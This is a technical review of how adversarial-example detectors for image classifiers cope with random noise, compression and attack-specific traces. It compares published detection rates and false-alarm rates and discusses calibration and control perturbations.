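
A detector doesn't need noisy images as unattacked training examples if it already treats them like clean ones without having seen any. Most of the evidence comes from detectors trained only on benign images, and their results vary widely. The density model in *PixelDefend* rated almost every randomly perturbed image as abnormal, while some later detectors flag mildly noisy images no more often than clean ones.

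Benign-only detectors have a clear advantage when an attack is new. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025, revised 2026), Yun, Masukawa and colleagues compared detectors on attacks that were in their training sets and attacks that were not. On ImageNet, the LID detector's AUC for PGD was 98.1% when its training set included PGD and 52.6% when it did not. A benign-only detector cannot lose accuracy this way because it trains on no attacks.

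### Scores tied to the predicted label

In *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?*, Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021) built a benign-only detector whose design should make it tolerate noise. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to 128 numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class on clean images with correct labels. The classifier's predicted label for a new image determines which pair rebuilds it. The score is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction.

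Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a picture of a cat "dog". The decoder for dogs then reconstructs the cat as a dog, which produces a large error. If random noise leaves the label at "cat", the decoder for cats reconstructs the image, and the error rises only by the noise that decoder fails to reproduce. The detector flags an image if few clean training images have an error as large.

Kalaria and colleagues also ran three other models on MNIST: MagNet (an ordinary autoencoder), PuVAE (a variational autoencoder) and Defense-GAN (a generative network). PuVAE's creators designed it to remove perturbations, so Kalaria and colleagues used its reconstruction error as a detection score. The table gives AUCs against clean images. For random noise, the ideal AUC is 0.5, which means that noisy images score no higher than clean ones.

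| Compared with clean MNIST images | PuVAE | MagNet | Defense-GAN | Kalaria and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| FGSM | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| FGSM, L2 version | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| DeepFool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

PuVAE was more likely to flag images with random noise than images attacked with the L2 version of FGSM. Defense-GAN handled noise as well as the new detector did but missed many more attacks, so an AUC near 0.5 for noise is not enough to make a detector good.

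The noise in this test was weak. It changed each MNIST pixel by a uniformly random amount of up to 0.1 and raised the classifier's error rate only from 2.2% to 2.3%. FGSM changed each pixel by 0.15. The standard deviation of uniform noise is its limit divided by √3, so the noise's L2 norm before clipping was only about 38% of FGSM's.

The CIFAR-10 results allow a fairer comparison because the noise and the L2 version of FGSM had the same L2 norm. The noise had a limit of 8/255, which gives a norm of (8/255)/√3 × 55.4, or 1.0. The AUC was 0.51 for the noise, but only 0.63 for FGSM. The detector responds little to the noise partly because it responds little to any disturbance of this size. Even at the best threshold for FGSM, its false-positive rate and the share of attacks it missed add up to about 0.70, compared with 1 for flagging images at random. It did better against Carlini-Wagner, with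 an AUC of 0.86.

Feinman and colleagues included noisy images in the negative class of their evaluation, so Kalaria and colleagues are wrong to state that it did not explicitly test random noise. It would be fairer to object that Feinman and colleagues pooled the noisy images with clean ones when computing AUCs.

*Feature-Filter* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses the predicted label in a simpler way. Its detector removes fine detail from an image, classifies the result, and flags the image if the label has changed. To remove detail, it uses the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from coarse to fine. It keeps only the coarsest share α of the patterns in each direction, so at α = 0.5 it keeps a quarter of all the patterns. Independent pixel noise of equal strength everywhere is spread evenly over the patterns, so this setting also removes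 about three quarters of the squared noise.

On ImageNet with α = 0.7, the detector caught all 50 images made with the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack and passed 98% of clean images. Liu and colleagues report that, at the same setting, it correctly handled 77.7% of images with Gaussian noise, 78.4% with Poisson noise (which grows with brightness) and 71.8% with salt-and-pepper noise. If these figures are pass rates, the false-positive rates were 22% to 28%. A looser count based on the classifier's five most likely labels raises the three figures to between 87.9% and 93.2%, but the paper does not show how many attacks would pass under that rule.

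These figures may show how often the classifier still recognises the object after filtering, rather than pass rates. With the mildest filter, the five-label figures are 93.3% to 94.7%, close to the 93.7% that Liu and colleagues give as the classifier's ordinary accuracy by the same measure. If the figures are accuracies, the false-positive rate could be much lower. Liu and colleagues also do not state how strong the noise was.

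### False alarms rise with the strength of the noise

Yun and colleagues provide more informative tests, because they tried several strengths of noise. Their detector combines two scores fitted only on benign images:

- For the first score, small networks learn to rebuild the activations of earlier layers from those of the last one. Attacks often produce large errors at a few layers.
- For the second score, the detector applies mild transformations to the image and measures how much the classifier's output changes relative to its activations.

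The detector converts each of an image's two scores to a position on a standard bell curve, based on how benign images score, then adds the squares of the positions. For example, positions 1 and 2 give a combined score of 1 + 4 = 5.

The threshold for 5% false positives comes from sorting the combined scores of n further benign images and taking the one at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, which is the 4,751st for 5,000 images. The expected false-positive rate is then at most 5% if future unattacked images come from the same distribution as these. In a test on CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 279 of 5,000 new clean images, or 5.58%, which is within the range expected by chance.

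The researchers then added random noise to test images and kept only the copies that did not change the classifier's prediction. The table shows the share of these that the detector flagged.

| Noise strength | Threshold for 1% on clean images | Threshold for 5% | Threshold for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.93% | 4.77% | 9.27% |
| 8/255 | 1.05% | 4.46% | 8.04% |
| 32/255 | 12.38% | 17.51% | 22.16% |

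Noise up to 8/255 barely changed the false-positive rate, although the detector had never trained on noisy images. At 32/255, the rate was 11 to 13 percentage points above the intended one at all three thresholds. Roughly an eighth of the images with this much noise seem to score above the strictest threshold, while the rest score much like clean images. Moving from the 5% to the 1% setting therefore removes four fifths of the false alarms on clean images but less than a third of those on noisy ones.

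The test does not cover the noise strength that matters most for comparison with noisy negatives. Yun and colleagues do not specify the noise distribution, but if it was uniform, its standard deviation was about 0.018 at 8/255 and 0.072 at 32/255. Gaussian noise that matches Feinman and colleagues' FGSM attack on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 0.049, between those two values.

### The noisy images that these tests leave out

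Liu et al. and Yun et al. both tested only noise that left the classifier's prediction unchanged. This separates harmless noise from noise that causes errors, but a detector in use receives both. If noise at 32/255 changed the classifier's prediction on 20% of images, the measured rate of 17.51% would apply only to the other 80% and contribute 14 percentage points to the overall rate. The detector might flag anywhere from none to all of the remaining 20%, so the overall rate could be between 14% and 34%.

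The true rate is probably well above the lower end. The second score in *A Few Large Shifts* gives more weight to images on which the classifier is unsure, as it tends to be on noisy images that have just crossed a decision boundary. The autoencoder that Kalaria and colleagues use is even more prone to false alarms on such images. If noise changes the label from "cat" to "dog", the decoder for dogs has to rebuild a cat, as it would after an attack. Kalaria and colleagues kept these images in their test, but the noise raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 only from 8.9% to 9.4%, so there were too few of them to affect the AUC much.

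An alarm on a misclassified noisy image counts as false if images are labeled by their origin, but not if they are labeled by their effect on the classifier. Testing only noise that leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged avoids this question, but the results don't give operators the figure they need to predict their total number of alarms.

### What noise costs in deployment

Suppose that 20% of a system's unattacked inputs are as noisy as the 32/255 images and the other 80% are clean. This share is an assumption, since none of these studies measures how common such noise is. At the threshold meant to give 5% false positives, the overall rate is

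0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 17.51% = 7.5%.

Out of 10,000 unattacked images, the detector would flag about 750 instead of 500, and 350 of these would be among the 2,000 noisy images. At the 1% threshold, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 12.38% = 3.3%, more than three times the intended rate. Tightening the threshold from 5% to 1% therefore raises the noisy images' share of false alarms from just under half to about three quarters.

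The extra false alarms matter because attacks are usually rare. Yun and colleagues report that their detector caught 86.8% of FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 at the 5% threshold. If 1% of inputs are FGSM attacks, the detector catches about 87 of the 100 attacks in 10,000 inputs. With no noisy inputs, it also raises 495 false alarms, so 15% of its alarms are real. If 20% of inputs are noisy, it raises about 743 false alarms, and the share of real alarms falls to 10%.

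### Recalibrating the threshold

An operator who knows that incoming images are noisy can set the detector's threshold using noisy images instead of clean ones, without changing the detector itself. Yun and colleagues tried this with five kinds of harmless change to the images, one at a time.

| Unattacked CIFAR-10 images flagged | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Brightness | Contrast |
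|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the clean threshold | 78.78% | 35.00% | 6.46% | 5.22% | 4.68% |
| After recalibration | 4.88% | 5.22% | 5.04% | 5.36% | 4.50% |

Pixelation caused more than twice as many false alarms as Gaussian noise, so a detector that tolerates noise might still fail on other everyday changes. The five changes tested did not include JPEG compression, which can also cause false alarms. The 35% rate for Gaussian noise is about twice the 17.51% at 32/255, perhaps because the noise was stronger or because the test included images on which the prediction changed.

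Recalibration brought every false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but this is almost guaranteed when the threshold is set at the 95th percentile of scores on similar images. How many attacks the detector still catches afterwards matters more, and Yun and colleagues do not report this for the five changes.

Their other results suggest that recalibrating for noise can make the detector miss many more attacks. With noise at 32/255, even the 1% threshold flags 12.38% of noisy images, so reducing this to 5% would require a still higher threshold. The detector caught only 57.7% of FGSM attacks at the 1% threshold. If both results come from the same fitted detector, recalibrating for this noise would therefore reduce the share of FGSM attacks it catches on otherwise clean images from 86.8% to at most 57.7%. The loss may be smaller for PGD, since the detector caught more than 99% of PGD attacks at the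 5% threshold.

An operator could instead calibrate on the expected mixture of 80% clean and 20% noisy images. Interpolating between the 1% and 5% settings suggests the threshold would then flag about 2.6% of clean images and 14.5% of noisy ones, for the intended 5% overall. But anyone with a poor camera would still set off false alarms more than five times as often as everyone else.

Yun and colleagues report attack detection rates for a related score after calibration, averaged over 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. This score compares each image with its clean original, so it would not work in deployment. When they calibrated it on cropped images alone, it caught 96.1% of attacks but flagged 22.3% of noisy images. When they calibrated it on a pool of cropped, flipped and noisy images, it caught 88.4% of attacks and flagged only 4.8% of noisy images. Calibrating on noisy images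 alone gave the worst results, with 79.8% of attacks caught and 65.6% of cropped images flagged. Calibration images therefore need to cover every kind of harmless change that the detector will encounter.

### Noise in transmitted activations

Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, studied noise in the classifier's activations rather than in the image. In collaborative inference, a small device runs the first layers of a network and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. An attacker who intercepts the transmission can replace the activations with artificial ones that lead to a wrong label. The detector faces the same problem of telling attacks from noise, although these are not adversarial examples in the usual sense because the attacker never alters the image.

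The noise came in bursts, with large errors in a few activations. At a level that Yousefi and Debroy call severe, it lowered the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 0.57 percentage points. But noise raised the false-positive rate of a variational autoencoder detector fitted on clean activations from 0.4% to 30.1%, while the share of attacks the detector caught stayed at about 95%.

Their solution is to fit the detector on unattacked activations that may already contain noise. They also add features based on the median, including the median absolute deviation of the reconstruction errors, which is the median distance of the errors from their own median. If five errors are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, their mean is 3 and their median absolute deviation is 1. If a burst of noise turns the 5 into 100, the mean rises to 22, but the median absolute deviation stays at 1. An attack that disturbs most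 activations can raise both measures. The median absolute deviation should therefore help the detector tell attacks from bursts, but probably not from Gaussian noise, which disturbs every activation.

The new detector, whose normal training data included noise, reached AUCs of up to 0.9 under noise. Its performance approached chance as the noise grew stronger, because noisy and attacked activations overlapped more.

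### When researchers count a disturbance as an attack

A high detection rate can also hide false alarms if researchers count a harmless disturbance as an attack. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, compare an image's neighbours in two spaces, one of the classifier's activations and one of pixel values rounded up or down to a prime number according to a secret key. An attack should disturb the image's neighbourhood more in the activation space than in the pixel space. They measure the mismatch partly with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances within one set of points with those within another. A support vector machine then classifies the image as clean or adversarial.

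The detector's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 95% for 12 of 13 attacks and 85.7% for the other, Gaussian blur. Kaul and colleagues define accuracy as the share of inputs correctly classified as clean or adversarial, so flagging a blurred image counts as correct. If the test had equal numbers of clean and blurred images, the detector must have flagged at least 71.4% of the blurred ones. An operator who regards blur as harmless would count all of these as false positives. Under the same assumption, the Mahalanobis detector's accuracy of 49.8% on this test means that it flagged about as many blurred images as clean ones, which is what this operator would want.

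A high "detection accuracy" under Gaussian noise could mean either that the detector flags noisy images or that it still separates attacked from unattacked images when both are noisy. Only the false-positive rate on noisy, unattacked images would distinguish the two.

The theory behind the detector gives no reason to expect it to distinguish attacks from random noise. Kaul and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation only by a limit on its largest pixel change, so it need not cause an error. Under their assumptions, the guaranteed gap between clean and perturbed images grows with the size of the perturbation. Taken literally, this guarantee also covers random noise, so sufficiently strong noise would be detectable too.

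### Choosing between the remedies

None of these studies compares noisy negatives, recalibration and label-dependent scores on the same classifier and noise, but the differences in how these three approaches work suggest when each would help.

Recalibrating a detector cannot change how it ranks images. Suppose a detector uses two features, both near 0 for clean images. A noisy image has the values 3 and 0, a strong attack has 3 and 2, and a weak attack has 1 and 2. If a detector trained without noisy images adds the squares of these values, it scores the noisy image 9, the strong attack 13 and the weak attack 5. To stop flagging the noisy image, an operator has to raise the threshold to at least 9, which makes the detector miss the weak attack. A detector trained with noisy images as unattacked examples can learn to use only the second feature, and a threshold of 1 on that feature catches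 both attacks without flagging the noisy image.

Noisy negatives provide this benefit only if the training set also contains attacked examples, and the detector may then fail on attacks it has not seen, as the LID detector did with PGD. Recalibration needs only unattacked images from the setting where the detector will be used. It suits a camera whose noise is mild and constant better than a service that receives images of every quality. Such a service could use a separate threshold for noisy images, but attackers might then add noise to their images to get the more lenient threshold.

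A score that depends on the predicted label needs no noisy or attacked examples, and it works best when the classifier is robust to noise. When noise changes the prediction, the image scores much like an attacked one. Training the autoencoder on noisy images as well would help it reproduce noise but would not solve this problem, because the wrong label would still select the wrong decoder.

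## Evidence that detectors learn traces of the noise or the attack procedure

Matching random noise to an attack by L2 norm prevents a detector from telling them apart by the overall size of the perturbation. The two perturbations can still differ in how large the individual changes are, where they fall in the image and how the software stored the result. A detector could use these differences to distinguish attacked images from noisy ones without learning anything about the classifier's errors. There is good evidence that attacks leave such traces, but much less evidence on whether detectors trained with noisy images as negatives rely on them.

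### Cues that remain when the sizes match

FGSM moves almost every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, while Gaussian noise makes many small changes and a few large ones. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the changes divided by the square of their average square, captures this difference. It is ε⁴/(ε²)² = 1 for FGSM and 3σ⁴/σ⁴ = 3 for Gaussian noise with σ = ε, which has the same L2 norm. A program given the perturbations themselves could use a few dozen values to tell the two apart, without using the classifier.

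A detector receives only the finished image, so it would first have to estimate the perturbation. One way is to predict each pixel from its neighbours and subtract the prediction from the actual value. Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, predict each pixel by adding half of each of the four nearest neighbours and subtracting a quarter of each of the four diagonal ones. In a flat area the prediction would be exact without a perturbation, so the difference comes entirely from the perturbation, but it combines the changes to nine pixels. If the signs of those changes are independent, combining them raises the kurtosis of an FGSM perturbation from 1 to 2.5, while that of Gaussian noise stays at 3. The smaller gap is still measurable over a large flat area, though the detail in a textured photograph could hide it.

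On MNIST, a detector could distinguish FGSM images from Gaussian-noised ones by their background pixel values, without a filter. After FGSM and clipping, every pixel that was black is either 0 or exactly ε, whereas Gaussian noise and clipping leave a continuous range of greys in the background.

Clipping can also leave a cue in colour photographs, because the number of fully saturated pixels depends partly on which perturbation an image received. On CIFAR-10, FGSM pushes a pixel value of 0.97 to the maximum of 1 about half the time, while matching noise with σ = 0.049 does so 27% of the time. FGSM can never push a value of 0.90 to the maximum, but the noise does so about 2% of the time.

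Rounding matters most for faint attacks. BIM-A's perturbations on CIFAR-10 have a mean norm of 0.48, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.0087 per value, or 2.2 of the 256 brightness levels. Clean images usually come from files with whole-number levels, while attack software often works with fractions. If the attacked images aren't rounded, a detector trained only on clean and attacked images could succeed by detecting fractional levels. Unrounded noisy negatives remove this cue because they contain fractions too. Rounding only the noisy images or only the attacked ones would create a new cue.

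Even if the researcher rounds both the noised and the attacked images, the pattern of changes can differ. Gaussian noise of this strength would leave about 18% of values unchanged after rounding, whereas a uniform shift of 2.2 levels would leave none. BIM's repeated steps also produce a regular pattern before rounding. After three steps of size α, each value has typically moved up or down by either α or 3α.

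These cues follow from arithmetic, but that does not establish that any published detector used them. Ma and colleagues' LID detector probably did not depend on pixel-level traces of the attack, because its LID estimates separated Carlini-Wagner images from the rest only in the late, fully connected layers. The Benford-Fourier detector could more easily have used such traces, since its features describe the shape of the distribution of activations in every layer, including early ones that respond to fine texture.

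### Detectors that never consult the classifier

The clearest experimental evidence of traces comes from detectors that use only the image. If such a detector detects attacks on a classifier it has no access to, it must be responding to some property of the perturbed image.

In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) built a detector using the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). They attacked CIFAR-10 images that a VGG-16 network had classified correctly and kept the successful attacks. They then trained a logistic regression on the magnitudes for about 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, with a fifth of the data held back for testing. For FGSM, BIM and PGD, no pixel value changed by more than 0.03. The table compares this detector's AUCs with those of three detectors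 that use the network's activations.

| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | BIM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitudes in the image | 99.7% | 97.8% | 97.9% | 60.9% | 56.1% |
| LID | 90.8% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 86.6% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.8% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Phases in the activations | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 92.2% | 93.3% |

Against FGSM, BIM and PGD, the image-only detector beat LID and scored no more than two points below the Mahalanobis detector, so a high AUC against these attacks is weak evidence that a detector has learned anything about the classifier. Against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the image-only detector did little better than chance, so the activation-based detectors must have detected something that does not show in the image's magnitudes. Both attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works, which probably explains why they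 leave so little trace in the spectrum.

Harder and colleagues found the same division when they applied the method to different layers of the network. The method already detected BIM from the image and the first layer, with an AUC of 97.5%. For DeepFool, the AUC rose from 62.1% at that stage to 94.8% in the last layers.

They also tested parts of the image's spectrum separately. For BIM, the two middle bands gave AUCs of 98.0% and 98.5%, while the outer two gave 53.8% and 59.0%. They conclude that attacks mostly affect medium frequencies. This may be a misreading, because the two halves of a real image's Fourier spectrum mirror each other. If the bands are simply ranges of the transform's index, the outer two cover the same frequencies, and so do the middle two. The informative bands could then contain either the highest or the lowest frequencies, depending on how the software orders the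 frequencies.

Other image-only studies also find that the strength of the trace depends on the attack. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (Shah, Khakhi and colleagues, 2021) reports 99% accuracy for FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 but only 50% for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet, although the dataset changed along with the attack. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) extends the Fourier approach to AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, again with a version that uses no information about the target network. Carlini-Wagner images do contain traces, however. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) reports detecting them accurately with features from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images.

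Schöttle and colleagues used their neighbour-prediction filter, an early steganalysis method, to detect PGD attacks on MNIST. They averaged the differences between actual and predicted pixel values across each image, giving less weight to busy areas, and set the detection threshold at the highest average among 50,000 clean training images. The filter detected 52.9% of attacks at ε = 0.10, 98.2% at 0.15 and all at 0.20 and above. They report no false positives on clean images.

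The filter did much worse against attacks on a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist them, catching only 4.7% at ε = 0.30. Schöttle and colleagues found that these attacks change neighbouring pixels more uniformly, which makes the pixels easier to predict. The filter is clearly responding to texture, since a PGD image that defeats a robust network is just as adversarial as one that defeats an ordinary network.

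None of these image-only results shows what a detector would learn from noisy negatives, because the Fourier and neighbour-prediction experiments used clean images for training or calibration, with no noisy group. Independent pixel noise adds equal power at every frequency, on average, and its values can't be predicted from neighbouring pixels. A detector that relied on extra fine detail might therefore flag such noise, and noisy negatives would correct this. However, a detector could still pass a test on matched noise by recognising the particular shape of an attack's spectrum, without using any information about the classifier.

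### Clustered attacks and evenly spread noise

*NoiseCAM* directly uses a difference in spatial pattern between adversarial perturbations and Gaussian noise. It generates its attacks with DLFuzz, a program that searches for perturbations that cause errors and also activate selected units. These perturbations tend to form clusters, while the Gaussian noise, which matches them only in mean and standard deviation, is spread evenly over the image.

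The detector computes two maps of the regions that support the classifier's prediction. One weights each set of activations as a whole, and the other weights every location separately. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a map of the suspected perturbation. A clustering program counts the groups of active points in this difference map, and the detector flags the image if it has more than three groups. In the published example, the difference map is blank for both the clean image and the noisy one.

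This is good evidence that the method distinguishes a clustered attack from evenly spread noise. It doesn't show how the method would treat harmless clustered noise, such as blotches from image processing. The paper also reports that scaling each perturbation to between a quarter and four times its original strength had no significant effect on detection. Many attacks may stop working at a quarter of their strength, in which case *NoiseCAM* responds to the pattern of the perturbation whether or not it causes an error.

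A second method in the same paper makes a stricter comparison by giving each image its own matched control. It removes fine detail from the incoming image, treats what it removed as noise, and generates at least 50 random versions of that noise with the same mean and standard deviation. It flags the image if the classifier's activation map shifts more than it does for the random versions. The paper found this method unreliable and less accurate overall than counting clusters.

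### Transfer from one attack to another

A transfer test trains a detector on one attack and tests it on another. If the detector learned a trace that only the first attack leaves, its AUC should fall on the second. Ma and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 with noisy images among the negatives in both training and testing, so their results apply directly to the usual procedure.

| AUC of the LID detector | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
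|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the attack it was tested on | 82.5% | 99.8% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| Trained on FGSM | 82.3% | 91.6% | 89.9% | 93.3% |

Most of what the detector learned from FGSM carried over to other attacks, even JSMA, which changes only a few pixels, so a trace specific to FGSM could account for at most a small part of the detector's performance. The losses of up to eight points could come from such a trace or from layers whose LID matters more for some attacks than for others.

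After the same training on FGSM, the uncertainty detector's AUC for BIM-B was 2.65% because BIM-B has the opposite effect on uncertainty. A logistic regression on one feature learns only whether high or low values indicate an attack, so it cannot learn a trace specific to FGSM. On the other three attacks, training on FGSM changed the AUC by less than one point.

Harder and colleagues found similar reversals with more complex detectors. A Mahalanobis detector trained on FGSM had an AUC of 100% on BIM, but one trained on BIM had an AUC of 20.0% on FGSM. This means that the FGSM images usually scored lower than clean ones, whereas a detector that failed to find its usual trace would have an AUC of around 50%. At least some of the features must therefore change in different directions under the two attacks.

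Successful transfer is just as hard to interpret. The detector that uses only the image's Fourier magnitudes had AUCs between 97.3% and 99.8% in all six transfers among FGSM, BIM and PGD. It must be detecting a trace that the three attacks share, since all three add steps of equal size to every pixel and stay within the same limit. In the two transfers between DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, its AUCs were 55.3% and 59.3%, as expected, since it could hardly detect either attack even after training on it.

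*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) examines which features different attacks share in a detector for models that combine images with text. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any image. Two of the attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, activated almost the same features, which the paper attributes to their similar design and perturbations. A third attack shared many features with them in an early layer but fewer in deeper layers. A detector trained on M-Attack therefore encounters few new features when tested on FOA-Attack.

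The same caution applies to other recent transfer results:

- *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports that a detector trained on FGSM was right 99.80% of the time on other gradient-based attacks, most of them variants of FGSM. On a less closely related attack, TIPIM, its macro-F1 (an average over both classes of a score that combines missed cases and false alarms) fell to 84.39%, from 99.25% on the others.
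- *FeatureLens* (2025) tests 16 combinations of training and test attacks and concludes that its features capture the essential distinctions between adversarial and clean images. But these features come from the image alone, so they cannot measure what a perturbation does to a particular classifier.
- *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains on PGD and reports strong results on four other attacks. Its conclusion is narrower: the detector does not depend exclusively on artefacts of PGD. The result for Carlini-Wagner supports this best, because that attack searches for its perturbation in a different way. The reported AUCs compare attacked images only with clean ones.

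Tests on MNIST include a case of poor detection that is unrelated to learned traces. Prabhu and colleagues fitted an isolation forest to four Lyapunov exponents of clean images, so it could not have learned the traces of any attack. It caught all images from PGD and DeepFool and 62% to 80% of those from FGSM, but only 4% of those from JSMA. They also trained a logistic regression on clean images and four of five attacks, then tested it on the fifth. The AUC was 0.61 when the held-out attack was JSMA and at least 0.97 for each of the others. JSMA alters few pixels and probably leaves the exponents mostly unchanged, so there was little for either detector to find.

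A detector may therefore fail to transfer to a second attack for at least three reasons. It may have learned a trace of the training attack, the second attack may move a useful feature in the opposite direction, or the features may contain little evidence of the second attack. Training on the second attack helps to distinguish these explanations. If the AUC stays low, as it did for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner with Fourier magnitudes, the features contain too little evidence of that attack. If the AUC becomes high, the original detector had learned the wrong weights or the wrong direction for the second attack, and a researcher would have to inspect the features to find out why.

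Transfer from noise to attacks is more informative, because random noise contains no trace of attack software. Chen and colleagues trained detectors on misclassified noisy images, and these detectors caught almost all attacked images, so they evidently did not need such traces.

### False alarms on compressed images

The best-measured example of a detector responding to an image's processing history involves JPEG compression. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) generated 1,002 fake faces and attacked them with PGD so that deepfake classifiers would label them real. To detect the attacked images, they cropped each image in three ways, recorded how the outputs of eight deepfake classifiers changed, and trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on the resulting 24 numbers.

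In a first test, the forest had an AUC of 0.981 and flagged fewer than 0.5% of unattacked fakes. On the images of a public competition, its false-positive rate rose steeply with compression. Kim and colleagues estimated each image's JPEG quality from the visible edges between compression blocks, because the organisers had not released the processing history.

| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | False-positive rate |
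|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50–59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60–69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70–79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80–89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

The false-positive rate over all 6,002 images is about 27%. Heavily compressed images might differ from the others in other ways, such as their source, so the table alone does not prove that compression caused the false positives, but a small controlled test supports that explanation. The researchers altered 20 real images and compared the resulting 24 numbers with those typical of attacked images, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. JPEG compression gave similarities of 0.92 to 0.96. Gaussian noise gave 0.89 at σ = 0.02 and 0.68 at σ = 0.05.

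These similarities suggest that strong Gaussian noise would have been a poor substitute for compression in the negative class, since it moved the features in a rather different direction. The attack may have contributed to the overlap. It simulated JPEG compression at quality 80 in every step so that the perturbation would survive real compression, and this could have given the perturbation a pattern similar to compression artefacts. Repeating the test with an attack without this simulation would show whether the simulation contributed to the overlap.

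Adding compressed images to the unattacked examples worked at first. Kim and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Mahalanobis distances from five layers, using 100 images each of four kinds: real, fake, compressed and attacked. It separated attacked images from each of the other three kinds with an AUC of 1.000. They then refitted the class averages and covariances on the much larger competition set, which made the distances 6.75 times as large on average. After that change, the regression detected none of their 1,002 attacked images. Although its training data had included compressed images, its weights no longer suited the scale of the distances.

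Compression can also hide evidence of an attack. Another of their methods measures how much a deepfake classifier's output changes when a filter replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. With the best classifier, JPEG compression at quality 80 lowered the AUC from 0.81–0.98 to 0.58–0.79 across four sources of attacked images. At quality 70 or below, none of the filters they tried gave a usable signal.

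### Stronger control perturbations

To find out which trace a detector uses, a researcher can replace Gaussian noise with controls that share more of the attack's properties. If the detector rarely flags Gaussian noise but often flags one of these controls, it is probably responding to a property that the control shares with the attack. The table shows what each control shares with the attack before clipping, assuming all have the same L2 norm.

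| Control | Sizes of the changes | Location of large changes | Frequency content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | different | different | different |
| Attack with its pixels shuffled | same | different | different |
| Attack with random signs | same | same | different |
| Noise with the attack's spectrum | different | different | same |
| Attack taken from another image | similar | different | similar |
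| Attack made for another model | similar | similar | similar |

Shuffling an attack's pixel changes removes the kurtosis cue, because the control contains the same values in different places. Randomising the signs also removes it, and keeps the large changes where the attack put them, such as along an object's edges. For FGSM, the two controls are almost identical. In their studies of classifiers, Goodfellow and colleagues used random signs, and Tabacof and Valle used something close to shuffling.

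Neither control should fool a classifier often if the attack covers the whole image, but the risk is greater if the attack changes only a few pixels. If an attack changes 100 values that all matter equally, the same changes with random signs typically move the image a tenth as far towards or away from the boundary as the original attack did. If it changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, they move it less than a fiftieth as far. When a concentrated attack goes far past the boundary, some of its random-sign copies would therefore still be misclassified, and the researcher would have to decide whether to label them by how they were made or by whether they fool the classifier.

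A researcher can match the spectrum by keeping the magnitudes of the perturbation's Fourier transform, randomising the phases and converting the result back to pixels. This keeps the L2 norm and removes the cue that Harder and colleagues' image-only detector uses. It also removes differences in the average correlation between neighbouring pixels, which depends only on the magnitudes. The pixel changes will usually have a roughly normal distribution, so the kurtosis cue returns for FGSM. This noise may also cause more classifier errors than ordinary noise, because an attack's frequencies may well include directions that matter to the classifier.

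A perturbation moved from one image to another keeps nearly all traces of the attack software, including its step pattern and texture, but it was not fitted to the new image. If a detector flags such images even when the classifier still labels them correctly, it is probably responding to those traces. However, the moved perturbation may still fool the classifier. In a linear classifier with two labels, the most harmful direction is the same for every image of a class, so a perturbation taken from another image of that class is as effective as a new one. Real networks are less uniform, but the most harmful directions for two photographs of similar objects may be close enough for the attack to succeed.

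A perturbation made for another model resembles a real attack more closely, since it also fits the image's content and lacks only a connection to the classifier that the detector protects. But attacks often carry over between models, so a researcher could not assume that such images are harmless. Kim and colleagues optimised their attack against 12 deepfake classifiers, and it fooled five further groups of classifiers 89% to 100% of the time. In the competition, it fooled the organisers' classifiers 90% of the time and those of other participants 58% of the time. They had designed the attack to carry over, so an ordinary one would probably do so less often.

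Discarding every control that changes the prediction would avoid mislabelling successful attacks but, like filtering noisy negatives, may teach the detector to track the classifier's errors. It is safer to use these controls first for testing, with separate false-positive rates for images whose predictions did and did not change. If the negative class used in training includes transplanted perturbations that still fool the classifier, the detector learns to accept them, and an attacker could exploit this by adding one perturbation to many images.
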